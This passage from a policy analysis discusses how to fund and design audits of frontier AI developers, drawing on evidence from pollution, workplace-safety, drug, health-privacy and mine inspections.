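A year later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court upheld a system in which a federal agency sets the charges that telephone companies pay into a fund that expands phone and internet access, even though the law contains no fixed cap. An assessment on AI developers would therefore probably survive a constitutional challenge if the law named the payers, the purpose and a standard for setting the amount.

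The CFPB's budget remained vulnerable even after its funding survived a court challenge. In July 2025 Congress lowered the bureau's funding cap from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5 percent, using a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. This reduced the cap for fiscal 2025 from about $823 million to about $446 million. The bureau's acting director had already declined to request any money for one quarter, on the grounds that it had enough in reserve. An AI law could avoid this dependence on one official's request by requiring the agency to collect a stated minimum whether or not its director wants the money.

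Congress also came close to moving the PCAOB's work to the SEC and ending its fee in 2025. The House passed a bill to do so, but the provision failed in the Senate because the parliamentarian ruled that it broke the special rules for budget bills. The SEC then approved the board's 2026 budget at about $362 million, roughly 9 percent less than the year before. The board remained outside the congressional budget process, but presidential appointees still controlled its spending.

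These episodes weaken the democratic objection. Congress keeps control of a standing assessment because it can vote to change it, but it can no longer cut an agency's funding by doing nothing. Under yearly appropriations, a deadlock freezes the budget or stops the work, while under a standing assessment the work continues until a majority votes to change it. When Congress has already enacted a duty, letting the work continue seems more democratic than letting a deadlock stop it.

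Charging the companies directly also avoids the problem that continuing resolutions cause in the first year. Congress could keep a regular check on the agency by setting a cap that expires every five years unless renewed. That would bring back some of the risk of deadlock, but only once every five years.

### Fees that lapse if Congress cuts its own share

Industry fees give legislators a reason to withdraw tax money, because the companies appear to be paying already. Congress tried to prevent this when it allowed FDA to charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. FDA may keep the fees only if Congress also gives the agency at least as much tax money as it did in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. FDA must also spend a minimum amount of its tax money on drug review, so that the fees add to the programme's public funding instead of replacing it. Congress still has to approve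 the fees in the yearly appropriation act.

Drug fees now pay for most of FDA's review programme, and FDA has usually met its goal of acting on 90 percent of standard applications within about ten months. Its duty here, though, is to meet deadlines for reviewing applications, not to inspect a set share of companies. FDA's food inspectors, who depend almost entirely on tax money, have the much worse record described earlier.

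The trigger works partly because drug companies cannot sell a new drug until FDA approves it, which gives them a strong reason to lobby for the minimum appropriation. An AI developer gains much less from an audit, so it might welcome a budget cut that ended both its fee and its audit.

Suppose Congress pays $5 million of the example's $11 million budget, developers pay the other $6 million in fees, and the fees lapse if the public share falls below $5 million. If Congress then cut its share to $4 million, the agency would also lose the fees, and its budget would fall by $7 million. At $2.2 million per audit, it could complete one audit instead of five.

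Congress may also relax the condition when it becomes inconvenient. A 2002 law created similar fees for reviewing medical devices. Congress then appropriated less than the law required, and in 2005 it amended the law to keep the fees going. This preserved the programme but made the threat to end the fees less credible.

A trigger would suit AI better if developers lost something they value when audit funding fell below the minimum. For instance, Congress could make federal preemption of state AI laws depend on a minimum audit budget. Developers who wanted a single national rulebook would then have a reason to defend that budget. Reducing fees in proportion to a shortfall would also be safer than ending them.

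### When the audited company pays its auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose and pay its own auditor. The best experimental evidence on that arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court there had required each highly polluting plant to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that it hired and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator.

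The existing system had reasonable formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar them for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while doing one honestly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the required measurements.

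The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Plants under the new rules had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the auditor. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the quarter whose readings were furthest off received 35,000.

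Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants.

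Changing who pays for audits can make them more honest without ensuring that they happen. The new rules did not improve coverage. In the first year, 70 percent of plants under the new rules submitted an audit, compared with 74 percent under the old ones. In the second year the figures were 70 and 64 percent respectively, and neither difference was statistically significant. Plants that did not submit an audit could legally be closed, but some disputed that the rule applied to them and others took the risk.

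Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment achieved without the back-checks or the random assignment. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks would be a weak deterrent if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work. The central fund used money raised for the study, and plants did not have to pay into it, so the experiment did not test how companies react to a levy.

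The results may not fully apply to AI. A second team can remeasure a chimney and compare the numbers, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Back-checks would work better on factual findings, such as whether the developer ran a test it claims to have run. Random assignment would also be difficult if only two or three qualified firms existed and one had a conflict of interest.

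Still, the conflict of interest is the same in both cases, and the FRONTIER Act has weaker safeguards in some respects than the system that failed in Gujarat. It does not require developers to change auditors after a few years or compliance auditors to hold a licence. Congress could keep private auditors but have developers pay into a common fund, which the Commerce Department would use to pay the auditors it assigns. The department could also have a second team recheck part of each audit. This would make the system more dependent on public officials, so the law would have to let the department spend the fund without waiting for an appropriation.

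### Private or government auditors

Who conducts the audits and who pays for them are partly separate choices, since a government can pay private auditors and a public agency can bill the companies it examines. Brundage and colleagues make the main case for private auditors, arguing against relying entirely on governments for the technical expertise, capacity and speed that frontier audits require. In their plan, competing non-profit and commercial auditors would do the work, and a body modelled on the PCAOB would supervise them and could withdraw their accreditation.

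The paper acknowledges that competition for a developer's business can turn audits into rubber stamps. It suggests other sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and large business customers in sensitive sectors, but does not choose among them. Several of its authors work for organizations that assess AI models or want more private auditing, so they have an interest in the outcome, though their criticism of the usual payment model runs against that interest.

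Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, challenges the assumption that private auditors are necessary. Her paper examines an OpenAI regulatory proposal that would require yearly third-party audits. She points out that governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as the US government does for cloud computing services. That reason is weak when there are roughly five frontier developers, and a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

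Her argument about numbers is convincing for yearly company audits, but government auditing has a staffing problem. Khan accepts that the government lacks the model access, methods and talent that frontier evaluations need, and she expects it to hire people from the companies it would examine. It would also share a small pool of evaluators with private firms. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on dedicated frontier AI safety evaluation in non-profits and government institutes combined.

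The risk of political interference is a stronger argument for private auditors than speed is. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Sexton reports that it did so after another company warned of a way around the model's safeguards, not after a systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision. An audit office under the same officials might treat developers differently depending on their relations with the White House, and Collin Burns's removal from CAISI suggests that the office's staff would have little protection.

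Private auditors would be only partly protected from this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to act on an IVO's warning, and the department could revoke the IVO's licence. Private auditors also face pressure from developers. Brundage and colleagues note that today's assessors depend on good relations with developers for access to future models, which may discourage them from publishing unwelcome findings. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, whoever does the audit.

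A mixed system would probably work best for the first few years. Government staff would handle classified testing, assign private auditors to the company-wide audits and recheck some of their findings. Khan also considers a mixed system reasonable, because the number of assessments may grow as developers release more models and use more of them internally. The system requires competent officials and private firms. If Congress can afford only a small public team, that team should concentrate on assigning and checking auditors, because the private audits would be hard to trust without that oversight.

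### What ten developers would pay

If ten developers split the example's $11 million equally, each pays $1.1 million. The table compares this with two larger budgets. The third column shows what a developer with 30 percent of the industry's AI spending would pay if charges were proportional to that spending. The last column compares an equal share with the AI spending of the smallest company that could count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, which is $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year.

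| Yearly programme | Equal share | Share for a developer with 30% of spending | Equal share as part of the smallest large developer's AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five audits, $11 million | $1.1 million | $3.3 million | 0.3% |
| Ten audits, $22 million | $2.2 million | $6.6 million | 0.7% |
| A $100 million agency | $10 million | $30 million | 3% |

Even if every developer were audited every year, each would pay less than the NRC's yearly fee for a single reactor. But equal shares of $1.1 million could be hard on a developer with little revenue. For one at the bill's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, that share would be almost 7 percent of yearly revenue. A modest minimum charge plus an amount in proportion to AI spending would be fairer. All ten developers should pay each year, including those the agency does not audit. Otherwise the five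 it selects would pay $2.2 million each, and every developer would have another reason to resist selection.

Charging in proportion to spending makes the agency depend heavily on its largest payers. Suppose two developers each provide 30 percent of the $11 million and one stops paying, perhaps because it is challenging the charge in court. The agency then has $7.7 million, enough for three audits instead of five. If it has already hired its 20 auditors, only $1.7 million remains for computing, which is enough for one audit.

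Dependence on a few payers may also make a regulator lenient. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks, received 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from Washington Mutual, according to a Senate investigation in 2011. The office's examiners found hundreds of serious problems at the bank, but their managers took little formal action before it failed in 2008. Savings banks could also change their type of charter and move to another regulator, which would then collect their fees. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

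An AI developer could not escape that way if federal law assigned the audits to one agency and offered no alternative licence. The law could also require developers to pay in advance and to keep paying during any legal challenge, with a refund plus interest if they won. A reserve of half a year's costs, $5.5 million in the example, would more than cover the loss of one year's payment from a developer that owed $3.3 million. Building up the reserve over three years would add about $183,000 a year to each developer's equal share.

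## Choosing whom to audit when there is money for fewer audits

Reserves and steady levies make shortfalls less likely, but an agency will still sometimes lack the money to audit every developer. It can then audit developers in rotation, draw names at random, or concentrate on those it considers most dangerous. It can also guarantee every developer audits at some minimum frequency and spend the rest of its budget on the riskiest.

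### Four rules for ten developers

Suppose the agency in the worked example gets $5.5 million a year, half the cost of its five audits. At $2.2 million each, that pays for two audits one year and three the next. With ten developers, a developer's average chance of being audited is 25 percent a year.

A rotation covers every developer once every four years, but a developer whose audit has just ended knows the next one is years away and can put off expensive safety work until then.

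Random selection removes that certainty. If each developer has an independent 25 percent chance of an audit every year, one that has just been audited is as likely as any other to be audited the next year. But each developer also has about a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of going four years without an audit. On average, about three of the ten developers would not be audited in that time, and the agency would have only a 2 percent chance of reaching all ten.

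Independent draws also make the workload erratic. In about 6 percent of years the agency would select no developers, and in about 8 percent it would select five or more, whose audits would cost at least $11 million. The agency could avoid this by drawing exactly two names one year and three the next. A developer would still have about a 31 percent chance of going four years without an audit.

If the agency selected purely by risk, it would audit the same two or three developers every year until its ranking changed. The other seven would have no audits and would probably come to expect none. Under the combined rule, guaranteeing every developer an audit every five years takes two audits a year, which leaves one audit every second year for the riskiest developer.

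| Rule, at an average of 2.5 audits a year | Longest possible wait | Developers with no audit in four years | What a developer can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Four years | None | Exactly which years are safe |
| Random, 25% a year | No limit | About three on average | Only the odds |
| Highest risk | No limit | Seven, if the ranking is stable | Whether it is near the top of the ranking |
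| Five-year minimum, remainder by risk | Five years | None to two | Its guaranteed audit, but not always the extra one |

The agency could also limit the time between audits, without guaranteeing any developer a year free of them, by raising each developer's odds every year it isn't audited. For example, the chance could be 10 percent in the first year after an audit, 20 percent in the second, 40 percent in the third and 100 percent in the fourth. No developer would then go more than four years without an audit. The agency would do an average of 3.3 audits a year instead of 2.5, so the unpredictability would cost about $1.7 million a year.

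### When the threat of an audit deters

Whether a quiet year matters depends on what the developer could gain from it. In the simplest model, a developer that cares only about money complies if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the violation × penalty > gain from not complying.

Suppose a developer can save $20 million by skipping safety tests that its framework requires. If the chance of an audit is 25 percent and an audit detects the omission half the time, the penalty has to exceed $160 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. With the full $11 million budget and a 50 percent chance of an audit, that threshold falls to $80 million. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, the penalty would reach $80 million after 80 days of violation and $160 million after 160 days.

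When audits rotate, there is no chance of an audit in the years when a developer is not due for one, so no penalty would deter a violation in those years that leaves no trace. But an audit of an AI developer can examine the past more easily than a factory inspection can. If the auditor reviews every year since the last audit, a developer that skips tests in a year without an audit still risks being caught later. The law would then have to make developers keep their records and old model versions until the next audit.

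The condition is a poor guide when a violation could cause a catastrophe, because it compares the penalty with the developer's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. The gain may also be very large. If skipping the tests let a developer release a model before its rivals and earn an extra $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $8 billion at the lower audit rate. Some developers could not pay that much, and a company that a smaller fine would bankrupt has no more reason to fear a larger one. A fine would also not reverse the damage.

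Deterrence has no effect on honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly believes its safeguards work does not know there is anything to fix, so an audit helps only if it finds the fault in time. With a 25 percent chance of an audit each year and a 50 percent chance that an audit detects the fault, the agency would find one such fault in eight each year. That is a good reason to audit a developer every year if its mistakes could be catastrophic, even if a smaller chance of an audit would be enough to deter cheating.

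### Whether random inspections change behaviour

Workplace inspections provide the best evidence that random inspection can make a site safer. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had no random inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent after an inspection, and their cost fell by 26 percent. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, added that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

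The researchers measured injuries by workers' compensation claims because company injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise while actual injuries fall. AI audits could have the same effect on incident reports, so a rise in a developer's reports after an audit would not necessarily mean that the audit had failed.

Levine presented the study to Congress as a randomized controlled trial, but a Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which other workplaces Cal/OSHA had considered in its draw, so they built a comparison group by matching each inspected workplace to another in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a selected workplace, so the inspected group may not have been fully random.

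A federal programme that ran from 1999 to 2014 allowed a stronger test. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used survey data from workplaces in hazardous industries to draw up yearly target lists. It put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest rates on a secondary list. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software randomly picked as many as the office could manage, as Johnson, Levine and Toffel explain in an appendix to their study. The workplaces that the software passed over made a natural comparison group.

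Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. The sample contained 16,141 entries on the lists from 2001 to 2010. The reduction appears close to California's, but the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance gave a weaker result. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, that analysis showed that inspections reduced serious injuries by 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries each, over about four years. This estimate narrowly missed statistical significance.

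Part of the difference probably comes from the control group. Within the next three years, OSHA inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had lost the draw, which makes inspections look less effective unless the analysis adjusts for it. The 4 percent estimate doesn't include such an adjustment, so it is likely too low. But researchers who choose an adjustment after seeing the data can also get an estimate that is too high. It seems safest to conclude that the inspections prevented some injuries, perhaps 4 to 9 percent.

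Both studies may miss much of the benefit of inspections, because they compare inspected workplaces with others that also knew an inspector might come. Neither study measured the effect of that threat, as Levine acknowledges for the California study. For a law that relies on deterrence, the behaviour of companies that are never audited matters as much as that of companies that are.

### A coverage duty with enough money to meet it

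In Gujarat, researchers tested what happens when a regulator gets the resources to carry out its required inspections. National and state rules set a minimum number of inspections for polluting plants, but the Gujarat Pollution Control Board had too few qualified inspectors. In the year before the experiment, about 40 percent of the plants in the study had fewer inspections than the rules required.

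Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, randomly assigned 480 of 960 plants to receive more inspections. About half of the 960 were also in the researchers' experiment on private auditors, but the extra inspections were assigned separately. Treatment plants were to have one guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of each year and a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in field experiments. That averages about three inspections a year. A plant could not relax after the guaranteed visit, because it still had a 96 percent chance of at least one more that year.

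The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but plants became only slightly more likely to comply with pollution limits. In a supplement to the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that this improvement was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard of evidence. About 18 percent of plants did not complete the final survey, mostly because they had closed, but the rate was similar in both groups, so the missing plants are unlikely to explain the result.

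Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. The regulator also seldom followed up on what its inspectors found. The supplement's figures imply that it took no further action against a plant about 70 percent of the time, even when the latest pollution reading was more than five times the limit. The penalty in the deterrence condition above counts only if the agency imposes it. If the agency imposes it in 30 percent of cases, the $160 million penalty in the example would have to be more than three times as large.

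Follow-up inspections also take inspectors' time. One plant in the supplement had four inspections and two closure orders in less than ten months before the regulator was satisfied. An AI agency that spent its whole budget on scheduled audits would have nobody left to check that a developer had fixed a serious fault.

### How much better targeting can do

When the Gujarat regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. The researchers estimate that these plants might receive ten such inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. The researchers then built a mathematical model of the regulator's decisions, fitted it to the experiment and simulated other ways of assigning inspections. In these simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution by three times as much as the same number chosen at random.

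The threefold gain depends on the model's assumptions about how the regulator and the plants behave, so it is less certain than the results of the experiment. The regulator's choices were far better than chance even though its information about pollution was poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

OSHA had also targeted its inspections by listing only workplaces with high injury rates. Using machine learning, Johnson and colleagues estimated that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would reduce injuries most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), they put the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured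 workers over a decade.

These gains are predictions from historical data, and nobody has tested them by letting the algorithm direct real inspections. The algorithm performed similarly when the researchers trained it only on earlier years, which makes it less likely that the gains came from information OSHA would not have had at the time.

Because OSHA relied on past injury rates, it could send inspectors to a workplace that had a bad year by chance and was safe by the time they arrived. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* points out that targeting by injury rate also misses workplaces that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. OSHA guarded against false reports by adding to its lists some workplaces that had reported very low rates or had not answered the survey.

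An AI agency that chose which developers to audit by their number of reported incidents would repeat this mistake and make it worse. Developers would learn that honest reporting brings an audit, and a developer whose model had a catastrophic flaw might have no incidents to report before the flaw caused a disaster. A better ranking would use facts that are harder to manipulate, such as the computing power used in training, the results of outside tests and the time since the last audit. The agency should also occasionally audit a developer because its record looks unusually clean.

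### Congress drops a fixed interval for drug plants

The U.S. Congress has already dropped a fixed inspection interval in at least one industry. FDA once had to inspect domestic drug plants every two years, a requirement that PharmTech, a trade magazine, called "long unworkable". In July 2012, section 705 of the FDA Safety and Innovation Act replaced it with a risk-based schedule that also covers foreign plants. The criteria include a plant's compliance history and the inherent risk of its drugs, according to FDA's overview of the Act.

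The change came roughly eighteen months after Congress imposed new fixed intervals on FDA's food inspections, which the agency has struggled to meet. Congress also kept the two-year interval for makers of medium- and high-risk medical devices, according to Healthcare Packaging's *FDASIA strengthens agency's authority*. It does not seem to have reached a general conclusion about which kind of rule works better.

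A two-year interval soon returned for makers of generic drugs. FDA had agreed to inspect them about that often, with adjustments for risk, under a separate programme in which they pay fees. PharmTech reports that FDA also aimed to inspect foreign and domestic generic plants equally often by fiscal 2017. The new risk factors included the time since a plant's last inspection, so plants would move up the list the longer they went uninspected.

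GAO reported in 2016 that FDA had begun to inspect more drug plants abroad than at home, and that the share of foreign plants with no inspection history had fallen from 64 percent in 2010 to 33 percent. The old interval for domestic inspections would have made this shift harder. But the new schedule explains only part of it, because foreign inspections had been increasing since 2009, before the law changed, and industry fees paid for some of the later growth.

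The Act requires FDA to publish the number of plants it inspects each year and the share of its budget that it spends on inspections. Readers cannot tell from these figures whether FDA fell short, because the law no longer sets the number of inspections it should do. An AI law that replaced a fixed interval with a risk-based schedule could avoid this problem by requiring the agency to publish its planned number of audits before each year begins.

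### For and against a fixed share

A fixed share or interval gives Congress and the public a number to hold the agency to. If the law requires five audits a year and the agency completes three, anyone can see that it fell short. Under a purely risk-based duty, the agency could complete three and say that only three developers had needed an audit. The number also helps the agency ask for money, since it can calculate what five audits cost.

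Fixed rules also protect developers and auditors from political pressure. If officials are free to choose, they can send auditors to a company that has criticized the President and spare one that supports him. The administration's unexplained restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 show why developers might suspect political motives even when the agency has good reasons for its choice. A public random draw would remove most of that suspicion, as would a rotation whose order officials could not change.

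The drawback is that some of the agency's effort does little good. In Gujarat, the extra inspections went to many plants with no serious violations. An OSHA inspection cost only about $3,400, so a few wasted visits hardly mattered. An audit in the worked example costs about 650 times as much, and auditing a low-risk developer could mean leaving out a much more dangerous one.

A fixed share may also leave out the developers that pose the greatest risk. An agency required to audit half of ten developers each year could pick the five smallest, whose audits are likely to be quickest and cheapest. It would then meet its duty in full without ever examining the companies with the most capable models. Setting a maximum interval between audits of each developer closes this loophole. It is also easier to combine with selection by risk, because the law can fix the interval and leave the remaining audits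 to the agency's judgement.

The agency's discretion over those remaining audits needs some control. Congress could require it to publish its risk criteria in advance and to give an inspector general a written reason for each choice. Developers would then know what makes an audit more likely without knowing when one would happen.

### Ten developers whose models change within months

Machine learning is of no use for choosing among ten developers. Johnson and colleagues had years of injury records from thousands of workplaces to train an algorithm on, while an AI agency would have only a few dozen audits after a decade. Officials would have to rank developers by judgement. That may not be a serious handicap, because they can know so few companies well and can usually tell which have the most capable models. It is harder to know which have the weakest safety practices, and the agency may learn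 that only from the audits.

The gain from targeting depends on how unevenly risk is spread. Suppose two developers each account for 30 percent of the total risk and the other eight for 5 percent each. If the agency can afford five audits a year, choosing developers at random covers half of the risk on average, while auditing the two riskiest and any three others covers 75 percent. With only 2.5 audits a year, random selection covers 25 percent and targeting covers about 63 percent, so targeting matters more as the budget shrinks.

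With five audits a year, the agency could cover most of the risk and still reach every developer. It could audit the two riskiest developers every year and rotate the other three audits among the remaining eight, none of which would wait more than three years. This would reach 75 percent of the risk each year. If the budget allowed only three audits, the same plan would leave one for the other eight developers. Each would wait eight years, and a mistake in ranking one of them could go uncorrected for that long.

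The speed at which AI developers release new models is a bigger obstacle to applying the older evidence. The effect of a California inspection lasted at least five years, probably because a machine guard or a better safety routine stays useful for a long time. Some results of an AI audit may also last, such as stronger security or a clearer rule about who can stop a release, but findings about a particular model will not. A developer that releases three major models a year would release twelve between audits in a four-year rotation, and the auditor would see most of them only after the public had used them for months or years.

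Shorter, more frequent checks would fit this pace better. The agency could give every developer a 25 percent chance each quarter of a check that takes 480 hours, a tenth of a full audit. With ten developers, the agency would do ten checks a year on average, for the staff cost of one full audit, or about $1.2 million in the example. A developer would then have a 32 percent chance of going one year without being checked, instead of the same chance of going four years. Auditors could not cover a whole safety framework in such a short check, but they could establish whether the developer had run the tests it promised before its latest release.

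These audits are also harder to keep secret than OSHA's inspections were, since a workplace did not learn that it was on OSHA's list until the inspector arrived. A developer will notice eight auditors preparing for a fifteen-week visit, and it may delay a risky release until they have gone. The agency can still choose the starting date at random and wait until it arrives to tell the developer which models and records it wants to see. It could also leave a few audits unscheduled each year for when a developer announces a major new model.

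Experiments like those in California and Gujarat could not show whether any of these rules prevents AI catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare and there are only about ten developers. Those experiments measured injuries and pollution, which are common enough to compare across hundreds of sites. An agency could randomize the timing or topics of its short checks and measure more frequent failures, such as missed tests or unfixed security faults. After several years, the results might show which kind of check leads developers to fix problems sooner.

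## Checking that the promised audits were done, and done in depth

An agency that cannot afford all the audits it owes can often report full coverage without stating anything false. It can count audits when they start, so that one abandoned halfway still appears in the year's total. It can skip the difficult parts of each audit, or read documents sent by the developer instead of visiting the developer's site. It can take companies off the list of those it must audit, as MSHA did with mines it classed as idle. Managers can also set timetables so tight that auditors have to rush.

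Outsiders can spot unfinished audits by comparing the number started with the number finished, and dropped developers by comparing this year's list with last year's. Someone has to read the audit files to discover that an agency has narrowed its audits. Rushed audits are the hardest to detect because they produce the same forms as careful ones.

### Health-privacy audits that tested 8 of 180 requirements

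The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to national rules on how American hospitals, insurers and their contractors protect patients' records. In 2009 Congress required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to "provide for periodic audits" of compliance, but it didn't specify their number, interval or depth. The department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) runs the audit programme.

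OCR audited 115 organizations in a pilot that began in 2011, and another 207 in 2016 and 2017. It then stopped until its 2024–2025 round, which covers 50 organizations, according to HHS's *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* cites an OCR estimate that HIPAA applies to about 822,600 health organizations and a million contractors, so the 207 audits reached about one in 8,800.

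The audits were also shallow. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) found that OCR tested each organization on at most eight of the 180 requirements in its published protocol. Only two of the eight concerned security, and they covered whether the organization had analysed its risks and was managing them. None concerned the physical and technical safeguards that protect patients' data from intruders. OCR did all 207 audits by reviewing documents. It had planned a smaller number of comprehensive on-site audits but never carried them out, and it told Congress that it had started no further audits for lack of money.

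OCR chose those two security requirements because the pilot had shown that organizations struggled with them. Looking where problems are likely makes sense when money is short. The desk audits found that many organizations had made negligible efforts to comply, but OCR did not require them to fix anything. It found serious problems at more than 70 organizations and opened only three follow-up reviews.

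The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that OCR make sure organizations corrected the faults found in its audits. OCR refused, arguing that it lacked the staff, that organizations could legally pay a penalty instead, and that requiring corrections might discourage them from taking part in audits it had made voluntary. The inspector general replied that organizations that pay a penalty must still follow the rules. In July 2026 it closed the recommendation as unimplemented, but recorded the other three, including one to test physical and technical safeguards, as implemented.

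Despite all this, the inspector general concluded that OCR had fulfilled its legal duty to perform periodic audits. The law didn't specify how many audits to do or how deep they should go, so it is hard to see how OCR could have clearly failed. The U.S. Code did require a yearly public report with the number of audits and a summary of findings. That made the years without audits visible, but OCR did not have to report what share of the requirements it had tested.

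A 2021 amendment could make the audits even shallower. It requires the department to consider shortening an audit if an organization has followed recognized security practices for a year, but does not authorize longer audits of organizations that have not. An AI law that rewards good practice with shorter audits should also allow longer ones when early signs are bad.

### The inspections at Upper Big Branch

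On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Independent Panel (2012), four experts who assessed the conduct of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) at the request of the Secretary of Labor, refers to four inspections before the disaster, as many as the Mine Act requires in a year. The Act also requires inspectors to examine the whole mine, but MSHA's internal review found that they had not examined parts of it, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB*. On a strict reading, some of the required inspections may never have been completed, although anyone counting visits would have considered the mine covered.

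Friction from a coal-cutting machine ignited methane, the methane explosion set off coal dust, and the dust explosion spread through the mine. The panel concluded that inspectors could not have prevented the ignition, but could have removed the fuel. If they had completed the required enforcement at even one of the four inspections, a roof fall that restricted the airflow would have been unlikely, and methane would not have built up. If they had acted on the coal dust in the preceding months, the operator would have had to make it inert or stop production. The panel judged that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and "possibly could have prevented" it.

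The mine's operator had made inspections harder. MSHA's internal review (2012) found that the company warned its foremen when inspectors arrived so they could correct violations before the inspectors got underground, recorded hazards in private production reports instead of the official books, and intimidated miners into keeping quiet. But as the panel pointed out, the company could not have hidden the coal dust throughout the mine or the missing roof supports.

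The internal review blamed the mine's owners for the explosion and found no evidence that inspectors had caused it. But it found that inexperience and inadequate training and supervision had limited the inspectors' work. According to Safety+Health, the review also linked the failures to budget cuts and turnover among managers. The mine was in the district with most of the missed inspections of 2006. The hiring drive that followed had brought in many new inspectors, which may partly explain the inexperience.

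Upper Big Branch is one case, and investigators looked closely at its inspections only because the mine exploded. Equally poor inspections elsewhere may not have led to an explosion. But the panel also learned from interviews that some MSHA supervisors had not known how poor the enforcement was. If they could not tell, Congress and the public were unlikely to learn it from completion rates.

### How an inspector's schedule affects the findings

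Even a competent inspector may find fewer problems when short of time. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied thousands of food-safety inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020). Inspectors cited fewer violations when they had already spent more time inspecting that day, and when a visit risked running past their usual finishing time. They cited more when they had just inspected a place with poor compliance. The study used ordinary inspection records, not a randomized experiment, so other differences between visits could explain some of the pattern.

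An agency that is behind schedule may rush its audits at the end of the reporting year, when it has to finish several at once. This is a likelier problem than auditors rushing at the end of the workday, which would have little effect on an audit that takes fifteen weeks. Giving each developer its own due date would spread the work. The agency could also compare the findings of audits finished in the final month with those of earlier ones, though with ten developers it would take years to see a pattern.

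### A public scorecard for an AI audit agency

A yearly scorecard would reveal most of these shortcuts. It should start with the number of developers the law covers, any added or removed that year, and the number of audits due, started and completed. For each audit, it should give the hours worked, the access the auditors had, the requirements they tested, the faults they found and the repairs they confirmed. It should also show how much money the agency requested, received and spent.

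The scorecard should separately record auditors' access to models, data and computing power, since the mix they need varies with the task, as Goyal and colleagues found. It should also record when the access began. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits to OpenAI, after they had pointed out gaps. A scorecard that recorded only whether they had received the transcripts would not show this delay.

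The scorecard should also show how long after a model's release its audit ended, because assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date faster than other kinds, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). They cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. Even if a fifteen-week (105-day) audit began on release day, it would finish about when the next model arrived.

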